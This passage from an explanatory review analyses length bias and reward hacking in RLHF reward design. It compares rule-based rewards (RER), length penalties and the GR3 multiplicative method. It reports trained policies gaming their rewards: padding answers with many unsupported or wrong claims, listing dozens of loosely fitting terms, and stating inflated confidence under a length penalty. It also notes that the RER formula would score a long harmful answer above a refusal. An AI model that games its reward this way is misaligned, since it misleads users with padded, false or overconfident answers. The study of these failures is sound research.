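The restriction to open-ended questions is the weaker of the two. The unbranched formula rewards length on every question, yet its coefficient was 0.86 on both datasets, and Kim and Seo counted its Anthropic-HH run as a success. On that dataset, its Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the relationship between two series follows a straight line, was slightly higher than RER's, at 0.96 against 0.92. Branching improved the answers to closed-ended questions, but the gold score could rise without it.

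As for relevance, length with only a repetition penalty reached 0.63 on AlpacaFarm. A standard approximation, the Fisher transformation, gives a rough sense of the uncertainty with eleven points:

| Reward | Dataset | Coefficient | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LI | Anthropic-HH | −0.66 | −0.90 to −0.10 |
| LI × RP | AlpacaFarm | 0.63 | 0.05 to 0.89 |
| LI × RP × QR | AlpacaFarm | 0.86 | 0.54 to 0.96 |
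| RER | AlpacaFarm | 0.97 | 0.89 to 0.99 |

The intervals for the three AlpacaFarm formulas overlap, so the coefficients alone cannot establish that adding relevance, or branching, helped on that dataset.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the checkpoints as independent. Each checkpoint continues from the one before it, and any two quantities that drift upward over a run will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. The eleven checkpoints of a steadily rising run are therefore closer to one observation than to eleven. Kim and Seo report one run per formula and dataset, and a second run with a different random seed could have shown how much the curves vary by chance. They also used the same 805 instructions to judge each version of the formula as they added features, so some of RER's lead may come from fitting that set.

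Other formulas might also have matched the gold reward model. Kim and Seo tried only a handful of combinations, and they did not report a gold-score curve for a length reward with a target, like the one Singhal and colleagues used. Such a reward removes the incentive for endless text without measuring relevance. Its poor results on Vicuna count against it, but GPT-4 judged those results, and they came from a different starting model.

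In the February version, Kim and Seo made a partial check with another reward model, UltraRM-13B. They used it to score an Anthropic-HH run every 1,000 steps as the policy maximized the same formula, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.97. That makes it less likely that RER's success depends on a peculiarity of StarlingRM-34B. But the comparison used about half as many checkpoints, and UltraRM also learned partly from AI feedback and did little better than chance on SynRel. Kim and Seo did not report the same test for length alone, so it is unknown whether UltraRM's score would have fallen as StarlingRM-34B's did. No other research group appears to have published a replication of the experiment.

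## What the finding implies for length bias and reward hacking

### When length is part of a good answer

Whether a preference for longer answers is a bias depends on what the extra words contain. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the judged quality of an answer into two parts. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They assume that quality rises with the sum of the two:

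$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Here z is the answer, x is the instruction, and e is the judge. D is desirability, and H is information mass, which they estimate with conditional entropy.

To vary one part at a time, they had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions under different prompts and compare the results with its ordinary answers. An ordinary answer pasted three times adds no information, and it won less than half of its comparisons, so GPT-4 did not judge by length alone. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also did badly when their information mass was close to that of the ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

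Human raters ranked the answers in the same order. The table gives win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers. The "enhanced" answers came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together.

| Answers | Human raters | GPT-4 | GPT-4, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The length-controlled win rate statistically removes the estimated effect of length. This correction moved GPT-4's verdicts further from those of people, which suggests that the effect is not only a bias of GPT-4's. Human raters may share some of the bias. When Hu and colleagues compared each answer with a reference of similar length, the gap between detailed and concise answers in the human ratings shrank from 51 points to 26.

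Bu and colleagues make a related argument in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), that reward models lose accuracy when a correction removes the legitimate influence of length along with the bias. Hu and colleagues also scored their answers with ten reward models, all of which ranked detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest. The researchers call this length bias, but human raters preferred the same order, so the ranking alone doesn't establish a bias.

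In a clearer example of theirs, the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. Such a question needs only a verdict and perhaps a reason, and RER, Kim and Seo's final formula, gives no length reward for questions of this kind.

RER roughly fits this division of quality. It measures information mass crudely, by counting distinct three-word sequences, and query relevance covers one part of desirability. RER multiplies the parts, whereas Hu and colleagues add them. Their experiments varied one part at a time, so they show that both matter but not whether a sum describes quality better than a product.

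### What GPT-4's win rates missed

On Anthropic-HH, answers were shorter under RER than under LI (243 tokens against 351) and more relevant. But shorter answers were not always more relevant. A policy trained on the reward model UltraRM-13B gave even shorter answers than RER, averaging 213 tokens, but GPT-4 judged fewer of its sentences relevant (83.1% against 85.1%). The RER and UltraRM policies both drifted off topic toward the end of long answers, and the UltraRM policy drifted further.

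The AlpacaFarm policies show how much the choice of test matters:

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | SuperNI score |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| LI | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| LI × RP | 41.6% | 13.1 |
| LI × RP × QR | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| RER | 37.2% | 34.9 |
| Gold model | 44.0% | 17.3 |

Adding query relevance (QR) left the AlpacaEval win rate unchanged but raised the SuperNI score by 9.5 points. GPT-4, the AlpacaEval judge, could detect the difference when it checked answers sentence by sentence, rating 81.3% of sentences relevant without QR and 84.8% with it. But the improvement had almost no effect on which answer it preferred overall. A developer who chose a formula by its AlpacaEval score would have had no reason to include relevance and would have rejected the separate reward for closed-ended questions.

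The policy trained on the gold model had the highest win rate but lost half of its SuperNI score. This is a large alignment tax, meaning a loss of ability on other tasks that comes with a gain in preference scores. The gold model is itself a proxy for what people want, so a policy can overoptimize it too, and the gold score would not show it. RER had no such loss on this dataset, so imitating the gold-trained policy more closely would have made RER worse in this respect.

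SuperNI scores need some care, because the test also penalizes wordiness. It uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order. If P is that sequence's share of the output and R its share of the reference, the usual score is

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the reference has five words, an output containing only those words scores 1. If the same five words appear in order within a 50-word answer, precision is 0.1, recall is 1 and the score is 0.18, although the answer is correct. Llama-2-7B-Chat has a 71.4% win rate on AlpacaEval but scored only 7.7 out of 100 on SuperNI. Part of the alignment tax therefore comes from overlong answers rather than lost knowledge, though an overlong answer is still a failure when the user asked for a single label.

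The February 2024 version also used FactScore, which splits an answer into factual claims and checks each against a source such as Wikipedia. The last column below is the product of the two averages before it, so it is approximate.

| Reward | Claims per answer | Supported | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 19.9 | 38.4% | 12 |
| LI | 56.6 | 33.9% | 37 |
| LI × RP | 39.6 | 32.4% | 27 |
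| LI × RP × QR | 42.4 | 33.3% | 28 |
| RER | 21.4 | 36.8% | 14 |
| UltraRM-13B | 25.8 | 33.6% | 17 |

The unbranched formula roughly doubled the number of claims. By the same arithmetic, its answers contained about 14 supported claims instead of 8, but also about 16 more unsupported ones. Query relevance did little to prevent these errors, since a false statement can be on topic. RER stayed closer to the SFT model mainly because it made few additional claims.

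### The same formula on stronger models

RER did not avoid the alignment tax everywhere. In the February version, Kim and Seo applied the same formula to three stronger chat models, and all three lost ground on SuperNI:

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | SuperNI score | Relevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 73.7% → 79.1% | 34.3 → 25.8 | 91.5% → 84.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 80.2% → 85.1% | 36.0 → 17.4 | 92.1% → 92.6% |
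| Mistral-7B (SFT) | 75.3% → 77.3% | 22.4 → 15.7 | 91.6% → 90.8% |

Vicuna-13B lost more than half of its SuperNI score while its answers became slightly more relevant. Rewarding length only in proportion to relevance, and only on open-ended questions, evidently did not keep its answers to constrained tasks short and exact.

The training data may be part of the reason. Vicuna's prompts and reference answers came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, whose answers are often long. These references could have taught the policy to write long answers even to closed-ended questions, though Kim and Seo did not test this. They describe the tax as small, but they compare their results with those of Llama-2-Chat, which was trained differently and scored below 8 on SuperNI at both sizes.

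Errors in the question types may also contribute. On AlpacaFarm, Kim and Seo replaced GPT-4's labels with those of a 7-billion-parameter model that agreed with GPT-4 on 86.7% of a test set. The SuperNI score fell from 34.9 to 31.2, and random labels reduced it to 28.4. The AlpacaEval win rate was slightly higher with the small model's labels than with GPT-4's, so it again did not reflect the loss.

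### A length penalty on every answer

Many developers now face the opposite task of stopping a learned reward from making answers too long. The simplest method is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every word or token. Like LI, this penalty ignores what the words contribute.

Lamparth and colleagues tested this method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The reward was

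$$\tilde R(x, y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x, y) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

where the first term is the score of a learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used three penalty strengths and trained four models at each, with different random seeds, for 600 steps. They then asked the models 1,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, along with the probability that each answer was right. As a check on general ability, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

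| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and did not change multiple-choice accuracy. But the models became more confident while answering fewer trivia questions correctly. Models trained without the penalty stayed as accurate and as confident as the original model, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause these changes.

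Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for this effect, in which removing one bias from a reward redirects the policy toward another. Their explanation is that hedging takes words and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. At λ = 8, a ten-token remark that the answer may be wrong incurs a 0.8-point penalty, whether or not the doubt is justified. They did not directly test whether the policies relied more on confidence to raise their reward. The accuracy loss at λ = 8 also varied widely, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

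The authors also surveyed 30 published attempts to reduce biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution, and none measured confidence in the trained policy. In five, including Bu and colleagues' work, true quality fell in at least one reported setting.

### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, make the length penalty depend on the quality of the answer. Their method, GR3, multiplies the reward R by a factor S that shrinks as an answer gets longer:

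$$\hat R = R \cdot S, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, \ell / \bar\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt, and α sets the strength of the discount. They chose α = 0.33, so an answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward.

Adding the length term instead makes the reward R + λS. A policy can then gain reward by writing less even if its answers are useless, because each unit increase in S adds λ whatever the value of R. When the terms are multiplied, a unit increase in S adds R, which is zero for an answer with no task reward.

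An invented example has a wrong answer of 100 tokens and a correct one of 1,000, with an average length of 550 and λ = 4:

| | Wrong, 100 tokens | Correct, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward R | 0 | 1 |
| Length factor S | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| R + 4S | 3.77 | 3.50 |
| R × S | 0 | 0.63 |

The sum gives the short wrong answer a higher reward. A smaller λ would reverse this ranking, but if the model found only wrong answers, it could still raise its reward by shortening them. Li and colleagues found that additive penalties quickly shortened responses and reduced task reward at every strength they tried, while the multiplicative version kept improving.

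Multiplication gives complete protection only when a bad answer's reward is exactly zero. With a continuous reward, a short answer with a reward of 0.6 would score higher than the long one in the example even if the long one had a reward of 0.8, because the products are 0.57 and 0.50. Negative rewards would be worse, because a smaller S brings a negative product closer to zero, so the policy would gain by making bad answers longer. Li and colleagues avoid negative rewards by subtracting a reference answer's score and passing the difference through a sigmoid, which gives a value between 0 and 1, though their stated reason is training stability.

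GRPO adds another limit, since it divides reward differences by their standard deviation within the group. If every answer in a group has the same positive reward c, then

$$\frac{cS - c\mu_S}{c\,\sigma_S} = \frac{S - \mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of S in the group. The reward cancels out, and the policy learns only to be shorter, however poor the answers are. The method therefore works best when the answers in a group differ in quality.

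Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used. The trained model performed strongly on chat tasks in AlpacaEval and in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
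| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Standard training doubled answer length, while GR3 produced slightly higher scores at almost the original length. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, standard training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9 as answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, while GR3 raised the score to 44.1 with answers of 859 tokens. These models could achieve nearly all of the gain without longer answers, contrary to what the early experiments with length rewards had suggested.

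These chat results don't include factual accuracy or stated confidence, so it is unknown whether GR3 avoids the overconfidence that a plain penalty produced. The two experiments also used different policies and prompts.

GR3 lowers the reward for a good answer if it is long, while RER raises the reward for a relevant answer if it is longer. They share only the principle that the effect of length should depend on the content. Whether it is better to penalize or reward length depends on how long the model's answers are before training. Kim and Seo's SFT models wrote answers of about 126 tokens on Anthropic-HH, while Qwen3-8B already wrote answers of several hundred tokens.

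### What a readable reward can prevent

The history of RER resembles reward bias substitution. Each correction Kim and Seo made removed one shortcut, such as copying the question, but left another, such as repetition.

Such shortcuts are easier to find in a readable formula than in a learned reward model, because the formula's terms can be inspected. When asked how to learn a language in an hour a day, the policy trained on UltraRM-13B recommended a "Method of Feigned Passivity", in which the learner pretends to forget words and grammar. The reward model's output alone doesn't show why this kind of answer scores well.

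A policy can exploit a reward formula even when people can see what the formula rewards. When asked for terms from different cultures that mean love, care or empathy, the policy trained on the unbranched formula listed at least 41, including the Zulu "Ngiyabonga", which means "thank you". Every new entry added distinct word sequences on roughly the right subject, which the formula rewards. The RER policy stopped at ten, but its list included "Betelehem", apparently the town of Bethlehem. No part of the formula checks whether an entry is true.

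RER also has no term that measures safety. If someone asks an open-ended question about how to hurt another person, a 300-word answer with a repetition penalty of 0.9 and a query relevance of 1 receives a reward of 2.7, while an equally relevant 30-word refusal with no repetition receives 0.3. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, 2.6% of the SFT model's outputs were toxic, compared with 3.9% for the policy trained on RER and 4.7% to 6.2% for policies trained on four learned reward models. Kim and Seo attribute the general increase to training only on prompts about helpfulness, and they warn that RER may be unsuitable for safety training.
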